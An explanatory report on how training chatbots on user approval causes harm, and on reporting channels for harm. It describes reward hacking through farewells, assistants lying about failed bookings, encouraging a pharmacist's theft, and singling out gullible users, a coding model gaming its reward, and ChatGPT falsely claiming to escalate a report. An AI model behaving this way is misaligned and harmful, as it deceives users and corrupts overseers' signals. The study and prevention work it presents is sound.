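Developers can combine a reward model for approval with others for helpfulness and safety. If they add the scores, high approval can give a harmful answer the highest total. In an invented example, a developer gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and compares a justified refusal with a harmful answer to the same request.

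| | Helpfulness | Safety | Approval | Total without approval | Total with approval at weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified refusal | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Harmful answer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

The refusal scores 0.58 and the harmful answer 0.55 when the reward excludes user approval. Adding approval at a weight of only 0.1 raises the refusal to 0.59 and the harmful answer to 0.63, which reverses their order. The safety score still penalizes the harmful answer by the same amount, but the refusal led by only 0.03 and its approval score is 0.7 lower, so any weight above $0.03/0.7 \approx 0.043$ puts the harmful answer ahead.

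Raising the safety weight above 0.35 would rank the refusal first again, but a slightly more useful or charming harmful answer could still score higher. When scores are added together, enough of one quality can make up for a lack of another, unless the scores have limits and the developer chooses the weights with those limits in mind. Constrained training avoids this problem by setting a limit on harm instead of weighing it against other qualities.

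### What happened at Meta

Meta's chatbot team trained a model on approval, helpfulness and safety together, without adding up three scores for each response. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their approval signal partly because hearts predicted which users would return. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week. Hearts were rare and came mostly in conversations about personal writing, recommendations or the user's bond with the AI.

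Han and colleagues tried to reduce the resulting reward model's bias against valid refusals by using a small safety classifier to remove the examples responsible, but this barely helped, and they left most of the data as it was. One likely reason is that filtering only removes examples. If a developer deletes the refusals that got no heart, the reward model still has no examples of refusals that deserve a high score, and it may keep scoring refusals low because they lack the warm tone of messages with hearts. Peng and colleagues and Movva and colleagues instead changed the labels on such examples, which gave their reward models evidence in favour of refusals. Another possible reason is that Meta's classifier missed too many of the examples it was meant to remove.

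Instead, Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward model and gave each objective its own set of prompts. The safety model scored responses to adversarial requests, and the heart model scored responses to prompts from real users, so their scores were never added together as in the invented example. Approval could still affect safety, because the same assistant was trained on all three objectives, and habits it learned on one set of prompts could carry over to another. If some of the real users' prompts were harmful, only the heart model judged the responses to them.

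Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model were trained, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Hearts at weight 0 | Hearts at weight 0.1 | Hearts at weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | (baseline) | +9.7% | +28% |
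| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger gain in hearts is well supported, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 37 percent. The smaller gain is less certain, with an interval of about 1 to 19 percent. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can send many.

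Helpfulness fell steadily as the weight on hearts rose. This may be because hearts, as a third objective, took up some of the training. At a weight of 0.3 for hearts, helpfulness accounts for 54 percent of the total weight instead of 70 percent. The drop need not mean that users' approval and helpfulness conflict, and Han and colleagues found that the two generally went together.

Safety and hearts did conflict. At a weight of 0.1, safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points and false refusals fell by 1.1, as one would expect if the model had become less willing to refuse anything. At 0.3, violations stayed at about the same level and false refusals rose most of the way back to baseline, so users got more harmful responses than before and almost as many needless refusals. The differences are small and reported without margins of error. They are consistent with the safety reward model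 containing most of the damage, but they don't suggest that it removed the bias.

The most visible change in the models trained on hearts was their tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People had often used a heart to end a pleasant conversation, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have received a heart. The reward model learned to score goodbyes highly, which trained the assistant to say them.

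With the highest weight on hearts, the assistant overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and sometimes ended conversations that the user had not finished. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, the assistant answered every message with another farewell. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Stronger training on hearts would have raised the score further, but they gave this habit as one reason not to do it.

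Both versions trained on hearts ended about half as many responses with a question as the baseline did. This change is harder to notice than too many goodbyes, and it matters more. Many of the questions were only pleasantries, such as "How can I help you further?" But if a man who takes warfarin asks whether he can take ibuprofen for his back and doesn't mention the warfarin, the assistant can learn about it only by asking what else he takes.

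## What models learn when user approval is rewarded

At Meta, training on users' heart reactions mainly gave the chatbot a cheerful tone and a habit of saying goodbye. In simulations that trained harder on approval, assistants learned to lie about failed tasks and encourage dangerous plans, sometimes only with the few users who rewarded this behavior. The best-documented case in a real product is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the user ratings contributed.

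### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained an assistant on the reactions of simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round the assistant held 160 conversations, and a second language model played the user and rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged over the probability $P(k)$ that this second model gave to each rating $k$:

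$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k).$$

The researchers treated the ten highest-scoring conversations as thumbs-up and the ten lowest-scoring as thumbs-down, then trained the assistant on these labels. The updated assistant was used to start the next round. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits thumbs data because it needs only single responses marked good or bad, while many other methods need pairs of responses to compare.

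The assistant worked in four settings. In therapy conversations, users described a temptation such as gambling or drinking and rated encouragement highly. In political conversations, they liked the assistant to agree with them. In the advice setting, they asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. In the booking setting, users asked for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event tickets, but the booking tool always failed and users could not see the error.

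Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medicine from her pharmacy and selling it to buy more cards. The trained assistant called the plan "clever" and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

In the booking setting, users gave poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to leave it out. Often it told them the booking had gone through. At other times it questioned whether the trip was a good idea, or asked for more details as if nothing had gone wrong. A real traveller would discover the lie at the airport, long after giving a good rating. OpenAI's audits also found lies about tools in ChatGPT, though they don't connect those lies to user ratings.

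Williams and colleagues built these settings so that harmful answers would earn approval. They acknowledge that a booking tool that never works and a harmful choice that reliably leads to better ratings are both unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how often real users reward harm, but it does show that an assistant can learn harmful strategies when they earn approval, even though it had to come across them by chance and its safety training worked against them.

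### Singling out the users who reward harm

Most people who ask a therapist about their gambling don't want encouragement to gamble, so Williams and colleagues made only a few of the simulated therapy users *gameable*, meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. The assistant saw a short profile of each user, much like the memory feature of a commercial chatbot. Gameable users had traits such as trusting the chatbot too readily, and the others were independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

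A simple calculation explains why a small minority is enough. Suppose that endorsing a harmful plan raises a gameable user's rating by $a$ and lowers anyone else's by $b$. If $p$ is the chance that this particular user is gameable, given what the assistant can see, endorsing the plan pays on average when

$$pa - (1-p)b > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

If $a = b$, an assistant that treated everyone alike would gain from endorsing harmful plans only if more than half of users were gameable. An assistant that can recognise gameable users gains however rare they are, because it can endorse harmful plans when $p$ is close to 1 and advise against them otherwise.

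The cue that identifies these users can be unrelated to vulnerability. In one follow-up, half the users were gameable, and the only difference in the profiles was that gameable users preferred red and the others blue. The assistant learned to target gameable users even faster than when the profiles described them as gullible, perhaps because the word "gullible" had prompted some caution. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, the assistant had to rely on the user's later replies and made more mistakes, giving harmful answers in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with the rest.

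Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when a model has almost no way to tell users apart. Their simulated users discussed personal troubles, and some privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The reward was the user's emotional state at the end of the conversation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct several times, varying only the share of validation-seekers, from none to half. They then gave each trained model 1,000 posts about personal quarrels from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues used. Forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

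Without validation-seekers in training, the model endorsed posters who were at fault about as often as before, or roughly 34 percent of the time. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised this by 3 to 4 points. To see what had changed, Zhang and colleagues calculated $d'$, the measure of discrimination used above for refusals, along with a second measure called the criterion:

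$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{endorsed, not at fault}) + z(\text{endorsed, at fault})\right].$$

A lower $c$ means the model endorses everyone more readily. As the share of validation-seekers went from zero to half, $c$ fell by 0.46 and $d'$ rose slightly, by 0.12. If the model starts by endorsing 61 percent of blameless posters and 34 percent of those at fault, after these changes it would endorse about 79 and 50 percent. The model could distinguish the two groups as well as before, but it told many more people in both that they were in the right.

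Some posts ended with a request to be told directly if the writer was in the wrong. The request gave no measurable protection, as endorsement of posters at fault rose by 11 points with it and 13 without it. But when the simulated users' wishes were visible during training, the model endorsed those who wanted validation at least 96 percent of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with everyone else. Williams and colleagues had found the same targeting.

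If real products behave the same way, a chatbot that remembers its users may learn to mislead the susceptible ones, and one that knows little about them may become too lenient with everyone. However, both experiments used language models to play the users, and Zhang and colleagues tested only small models on one kind of personal judgment.

### Why ordinary tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues ran their most harmful models through published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often barely differed from the original model's, and for the therapy model trained with 2 percent gameable users, they did not differ at all. The test questions did not include profiles of gullible users, so they seldom triggered the harmful behaviour. Toxicity tests are also poor at detecting advice like the pharmacist's, because it was warm and polite.

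Zhang and colleagues found something similar, even though their models had become more lenient with everyone. On a standard sycophancy test, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, but their endorsement of posters at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. The researchers recommend testing models separately on people who are at fault and people who aren't, and including explicit requests for honesty in the tests.

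A developer can do better by having a language model read conversations with the same kinds of users as in the assistant's training. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, this worked for open encouragement of harm in the therapy and political settings, but less well for the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings.

Reading the assistant's reasoning would not have solved the problem either. When the researchers let a trained therapy model write private notes before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A reviewer checking the notes for stated intent to harm would rarely have found any, and such notes don't necessarily show how a model arrived at its answer.

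### Two attempted repairs

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data from two public collections, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, into every round of training. Even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training data, the assistant remained harmful in the therapy setting. Its scores on the published tests improved, however, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the fix was working.

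Next they used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried a version that used the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. The judge often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

In the booking setting, the judge stopped the assistant from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Because training still rewarded undeserved approval, the assistant instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This also avoided an unwelcome error message, and the judge was less likely to flag it.

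In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that got through. This is probably because users gave the highest ratings to the most indulgent answers the judge allowed, so each round of training pushed the assistant to be more indulgent.

Discarding bad examples can also create a loophole, as Cursor found when it trained its programming model, Composer, on real users' reactions. Composer often has to call tools, such as one that reads a file. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was never penalized for those failures. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

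Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests, and that every such trick amounts to a bug report. This argument is fair for programming, where a user soon notices that the code hasn't changed, but weaker for medical or personal advice, where users may like a bad answer.

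### Whether larger models do better

Llama-3-8B was small even in 2024. Williams and colleagues got similar results with three Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, then trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings. Half of their simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model became with gameable users than with the others.

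In the therapy setting, larger models were much less likely to exploit gameable users (the correlation with size was −0.84). In the advice and political settings, they were more likely to do so (+0.81 and +0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between size and harm. The correlation approached the therapy setting's only after they also added explicit descriptions of vulnerable users and removed differences in how users wrote. Larger models seem to respond better to a clear warning that a user is vulnerable, but they are also better at noticing from a user's tone that the user wants approval.

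The protection in the therapy setting came from safety training. Two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no harm. The training method may also have helped. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, so a model could learn only from answers it was already fairly likely to give. Williams and colleagues used KTO and picked the extremes from 160 conversations, which gave a rare harmful answer a better chance of being rewarded.

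It was hard to predict which models would become selectively harmful. Three Qwen models treated gameable and other users alike at first, but differed widely from one another after training. Of seven safety benchmarks, only the one for sycophancy was much help in predicting selective harm, and it worked well in the advice setting but not in the therapy setting. These models are much smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026, so the results don't show whether today's assistants would resist the same training.

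Other simulations have found similar trade-offs outside personal advice. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 percent gain in sales came with 14 percent more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5 percent gain in social media engagement came with 188.6 percent more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), a small proportion of biased users was enough to make a model markedly less honest. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from users with no special access can put false information into a model's later answers.

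### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o between the model's launch in May 2024 and May 2025. The April 2025 update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately, including the extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and more recent data. The table is based on OpenAI's account.

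| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before release | Offline tests look good and users in the A/B test like the model, but some expert testers say it feels slightly off. OpenAI decides to release it. |
| Thursday, April 24 | The release begins. |
| Friday, April 25 | The release is complete. |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model is not behaving as intended. Late that night it changes the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. |
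| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts going back to an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours. |
| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed account. |

OpenAI's updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health.

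The A/B test could not fill this gap because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, and the company had just trained the new version to earn better ones. The new version was therefore likely to do well whether its answers had become more useful or only more flattering.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the decision in more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going.

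The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the release. Both could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. In either case, OpenAI gave the favourable ratings more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

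### How far the ratings were to blame

OpenAI added the thumbs reward, and the updated model was more sycophantic, but OpenAI is more cautious about the connection between the two. Its "early assessment" is that each of the changes may have contributed when combined. It believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

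Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from teams at OpenAI, who examined the update and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This supports the view that ratings played an important part, but neither account includes a test that removed one change at a time. Such a test could have shown whether the model would still have become sycophantic without the thumbs reward.

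OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had included among recent updates that were "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain the flattery in March. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how the company shapes its models. Ratings may therefore have influenced the March version in some other way.

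Users complained as soon as the update came out, and their complaints helped expose the fault. One had jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT had replied that it had potential. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI watched that weekend. Some users recognised and resented the flattery, even though users in the A/B test had liked the model on average.

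An earlier warning came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails expressed approval, but they were also safety signals because they suggested that some users were losing touch with reality. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

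### Ratings in training since then

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B results are good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and consider an extra trial phase for volunteers. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These commitments address the decision to overrule the testers more directly than they address the use of ratings in training.

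In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reports that the company has "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how, and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI also continues to track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. It did not say that it would stop using ratings.

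Waiting longer before judging an answer would reveal some of the harm. A traveller would have discovered the false booking, and some users who sent messages written by Claude would have regretted it. But satisfaction measured later is still an approval signal, so it would miss people who remain deceived and anyone harmed outside the conversation. Return visits are no safer as a measure, because HH did well on them and people who have become dependent on a chatbot return often.

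According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, a random sample of real responses showed 69 percent less sycophancy among free users and 75 percent less among paying users. The A/B result is more convincing because it comes from ordinary use and doesn't depend on whether users liked the answers. OpenAI still used people's preferences to train the router that chose which GPT-5 model would answer each request.

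Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

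## Collecting safety reports separately from ratings

A developer can keep approval and safety signals apart from the start by collecting them in different places. Users rate whether they liked an answer, and anyone who has seen or expects harm files a separate report that goes to staff trained to handle it. The staff matter at least as much as the form. When a user named Allan Brooks gave OpenAI a clear account of serious harm, the company replied with advice about his settings.

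### Allan Brooks and OpenAI's support staff

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Over nearly a month, it told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, urged him to warn the National Security Agency, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks realised that none of this was true. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, went through more than a million words of the chat record with Brooks's permission.

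Brooks first tried to report the problem in the chat. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When he doubted this, it told him that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had triggered another manually. A few hours later he asked about his report, and ChatGPT replied that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

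ChatGPT had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the model cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. According to Adler, OpenAI's safety tools do repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

A false confirmation can be worse than none, because a person who believes it has no reason to look for a real way to report. Brooks was sceptical and kept trying. Adler mentions that another distressed user, who died that April, had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of the product's features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. The model could also link to the real form whenever a user wants to report something.

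Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described what ChatGPT had told him, said that it had affected him severely and might hurt others, and offered the full transcripts. After some exchanges with an automated screener, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it had stored. He asked whether anyone had read his email, repeated that he was reporting psychological harm, and requested the safety or legal team. The second reply was a generic message about hallucinations that encouraged him to give a thumbs-down to any response that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic". He wrote a third time and attached files of excerpts, but the staff did not discuss what was in them.

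That second reply sent a safety report back to the approval channel. If Brooks had followed the advice, OpenAI would have recorded a month of delusion as one or more thumbs-down clicks, indistinguishable from complaints about a bad recipe. He needed a reader who could recognise a report of harm and pass it to someone with the power to act. A better form would not have helped him much, because his first email already included most of the information a good form would collect.

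Adler sympathizes with the difficulty. OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions, and many support staff are not equipped to help people in crisis. One case can't show how often reports like this fail to reach the right people.

### Companion apps

Users of companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, describe similar treatment. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 regular users of AI companions in November 2025 for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*. A few had tried to report harm and met with deflection, blame or silence.

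One participant had been using a companion on the app Nomi.AI to work through their emotions when it began to behave sexually. Neither the support team nor tricks from user forums could stop it, and after two or three weeks the participant deleted the companion. They also said that when other users raised problems in the app's forums, the lead developer suggested they must have prompted the behaviour themselves. Another participant got a "wall of legalese" from a moderator at Replika, a rival app, who suggested the participant had probably tried to jailbreak it. A third had filed a disability complaint against OpenAI and heard nothing for more than a month.

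Eom and colleagues recruited participants from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions and did not check what participants said with the companies. The interviews therefore show how reporting can fail, but not how often.

Some users report safety problems in public reviews. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 reviews of the chatbot Replika, written between 2017 and 2023, from Google's app store. They removed very short and long reviews and kept the 35,105 with negative sentiment. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. People read all 1,040 and confirmed 800.

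About 2 percent of the negative reviews contained this one kind of safety signal, and the rest were mostly about other things. To save money, the researchers had excluded reviews longer than 68 tokens, or roughly 50 words, which probably included some of the most detailed accounts. A developer reading its own reviews wouldn't need to exclude the long ones, but it still wouldn't have the conversations behind them. Some reviewers were worried about how Replika behaved towards minors, and a company can't investigate that properly from a star rating and two sentences.

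### A rating and a report

In a two-channel design, users rate only whether they liked the answer. Any reasons the developer offers for them to select concern taste and usefulness, such as "too long" or "didn't follow my instructions". A separate "Report harm" button is visible whether or not the user has rated the answer, unlike ChatGPT's current safety option. The woman who stopped taking her beta blocker could leave her thumbs-up in place and still report her chest pain a week later.

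The report itself needs four questions.

| Question | Possible answers | Why the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The reporter's own words | To tell harm from disappointment, and to record both when a message contains both |
| Who was harmed, or could be? | Me, someone I know, a stranger, many people | To find people who are not in the conversation |
| How soon? | It has already happened, within a day, later, not sure | To set a deadline for the first reading |
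| Were you the one using the assistant? | Yes, or no and my relationship to the user | To decide what staff may ask for and what they may reveal |

The third question matters because people often report a risk of harm before any harm happens. Eom and colleagues distinguish between ordinary friction with a product, a risk of harm such as growing dependence, and harm that has already occurred. A form with only the question "Were you hurt?" would miss reports of risk.

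Next, the developer asks for permission to read the conversation. The reporter should be able to share one answer, the whole conversation or nothing. One of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks might have looked only odd by itself, and a reviewer would have needed to read more of the conversation to see how it had affected him. The developer should ask separately for permission to train on the conversation, because someone describing a personal crisis may want the company to read about it but not train a model on it.

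The reporting system then sends a receipt with a reference number, a copy of the report and a deadline for a person to read it. The assistant should not write this receipt, for the reason Brooks discovered. If users can ask the assistant about a report, the assistant should look up the real status or say it doesn't know.

Safety reports go into a separate queue, handled by staff who don't also answer billing questions. The answer to "How soon?" sets the deadline for a first reading. A developer might promise to read a report within an hour if someone could be hurt that day, within a day if harm has already happened, and within a week otherwise. The deadline should be counted from when the report arrives, because if it were counted from when somebody opens the report, the report could sit unread indefinitely. Even an hour is too long for a person in immediate danger, so the form should show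 emergency contacts before the first question.

### What each choice costs

Every added question gives people another chance to give up. If $n$ people start a form with $k$ questions and a fraction $d$ of those remaining leaves at each one, the number who finish is

$$n(1-d)^k.$$

If 1,000 people start a form and 10 percent leave at each question, 900 would finish a one-question form and 656 a four-question form. Frightened or exhausted people are probably more likely to leave than people with minor grievances, so the real losses may be uneven. The developer can avoid much of this loss by saving the report as soon as the person has described what happened and making the remaining questions optional. It would then receive 900 reports, 656 of them complete, although it might be unable to contact the people who stopped early.

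A single checkbox marked "harmful" is quicker, but it also collects complaints about refusals. Suppose 10,000 dissatisfied users see the box in a month, of whom 100 received a harmful answer and 1,000 received a refusal. If 80 of the first group and 300 of the second tick the box, its positive predictive value is only 21 percent. If the developer replaces the box with the question "What happened?" and a quarter of those who would have ticked it give up, 60 reports of harmful answers remain. Sensitivity falls, but reviewers can tell most of those 60 from the complaints about refusals without opening every conversation.

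Users who call a refusal harmful may be sincere. The person who filed the disability complaint told Eom and colleagues about feeling stigmatised and punished when ChatGPT changed its tone and displayed a badge in response to an expressed feeling. Some refusals also cause harm, for example when an assistant won't explain first aid to someone who needs it. The form could offer the option "It refused or restricted me" and still let the person describe any resulting harm. Staff could then judge the refusal against the developer's written rules.

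Asking for the whole conversation will put some people off, and it may contain other people's secrets, but without it staff may have only a claim that they can't check. Staff also need a way to reach the reporter, so they can't remove every link to the person's identity the way Anthropic does with ordinary feedback. A separate team costs money, and it may be idle one week and overwhelmed the next.

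The figures above are invented, and the case for this design rests on reasoning and practice in other industries, not on trials with users of AI assistants. A developer could run such a trial by randomly assigning users to different forms, and should compare how many confirmed harmful responses each form uncovers. Counting reports would favour the checkbox, and asking users which form they preferred would only measure approval again.

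### Relatives and other non-users

The mother in Utah who could not find a phone number for OpenAI needed a form that worked without an account or a copy of the conversation. Relatives should be able to report that someone has stopped taking medication or sleeping, and say how they know a chatbot is involved. Teachers, doctors and pharmacists may need the same form.

Medical device makers already have to expect complaints from people other than patients. Health Canada's *Handling complaints about medical devices (GUI-0065)* lists pharmacies, retailers, medical associations and regulators among the likely sources of complaints, and advises companies to write down who might report a problem and how they can do it.

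A report about a chatbot conversation can involve more private information than most reports of device faults. If a mother reports a problem with her adult son's chatbot conversations, the developer can't show her his messages or even confirm that he has an account. It can give her a receipt, ask what she has seen, and tell her where to get urgent help. If its privacy terms allow staff to examine the son's conversations, they can do so without telling her what they find. If not, they can look for the same fault in an audit sample or try to reproduce it in tests.

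An open form also invites abuse. A hostile former partner could falsely report that someone is delusional, hoping the company will close that person's account. A report from a non-user should therefore start an inquiry but should not by itself lead to action against the user.

### Asking again after a few days

Some users discover harm only after the conversation ends, and few of them go back to correct their rating. They might report the harm if asked.

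A few days after an answer, a developer could ask a sample of users, "Did you do anything because of this answer?" and then, "What happened?" These questions can uncover harm even if the user still likes the assistant, whereas "Are you still satisfied?" would collect a second approval signal. The best delay depends on the subject. Two days may be enough for advice on a quarrel, but a user who asked for travel advice can't answer until after the trip.

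The developer should choose whom to ask without considering their earlier ratings. If it asked only people who had clicked thumbs-down, it would miss the woman with the beta blocker. It could ask more often about medicine and relationships than about programming, and correct for the uneven sampling with the same weighting used for audit samples.

The answers would still be a poor measure of how common regret is. Suppose the developer asks 10,000 people, of whom 100 regret following the advice. If 10 percent of the others reply but only 5 percent of those with regrets do, the apparent rate of regret will be 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent. If 20 percent of those with regrets reply because they are keen to complain, the apparent rate will be 2 percent. Each account of harm is worth investigating whatever the rate, but finding out how many similar cases there are requires an audit.

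Follow-up questions also create a privacy risk. The company has to keep the link between a person and a conversation for days or weeks, and other people may see a notification on the user's phone that mentions heart medicine or a divorce. Users should be able to agree to follow-up questions in advance, and the notification should not mention the subject.

### How device makers handle complaints

US law requires medical device companies to do much of what OpenAI's support staff failed to do for Brooks. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s Quality Management System Regulation took effect on February 2, 2026, and incorporates an international standard, ISO 13485, according to the agency's *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)*. Under that standard, manufacturers have to decide whether feedback is a complaint and whether they need to report it to regulators.

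eCFR's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2024), part of the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires manufacturers to notify the FDA of every complaint that meets the criteria in a separate set of rules, known as part 803. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* sets out the test. A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report information "from any source" which reasonably suggests either of two things:

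- its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury
- its device has malfunctioned, and the same malfunction would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again.

Neither criterion depends on whether the patient liked the device. A patient may like an insulin pump that once delivered a double dose and did no lasting damage, but the manufacturer must still report the malfunction if another double dose would probably cause serious injury.

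Under eCFR's *§ 803.53*, the manufacturer's deadline shortens to five work days if an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The manufacturer may learn of this need from any information, including an analysis of trends, so a pattern across many complaints can start the five-day period. The FDA can also request five-day reports in writing.

Under the 2024 text of eCFR's *21 CFR Part 803*, a manufacturer counts as aware of an event that it must report within 30 days as soon as *any* of its employees is aware of it. A support agent who reads an account of serious injury therefore starts the 30-day period for the whole company, even if the agent tells no one.

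After that, staff must investigate the event, evaluate its cause and seek any missing facts. If they can't complete the report, they must explain why and describe how they tried to get the missing information. eCFR's *§ 820.35 Control of records* lists what manufacturers must record about complaints that they investigate or must report, including the date, the details, the complainant's contact information, any correction and any reply. A company need not investigate the same fault twice, but it must record why it relied on the earlier investigation. FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* notes that even makers of simple devices that are exempt from the agency's manufacturing rules must keep complaint files.

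The FDA answered comments on the draft rules in *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). It allows a company to have several complaint units, as long as one group is ultimately responsible for coordinating them and they all follow the same procedure. It would not accept a system that left room for "multiple interpretations" of how to categorise or follow up a complaint. A company that doesn't investigate a complaint has to document the reason. Health Canada adds that complaint handlers should have suitable training and experience, and that the timetable for an investigation should depend on the risk to health.

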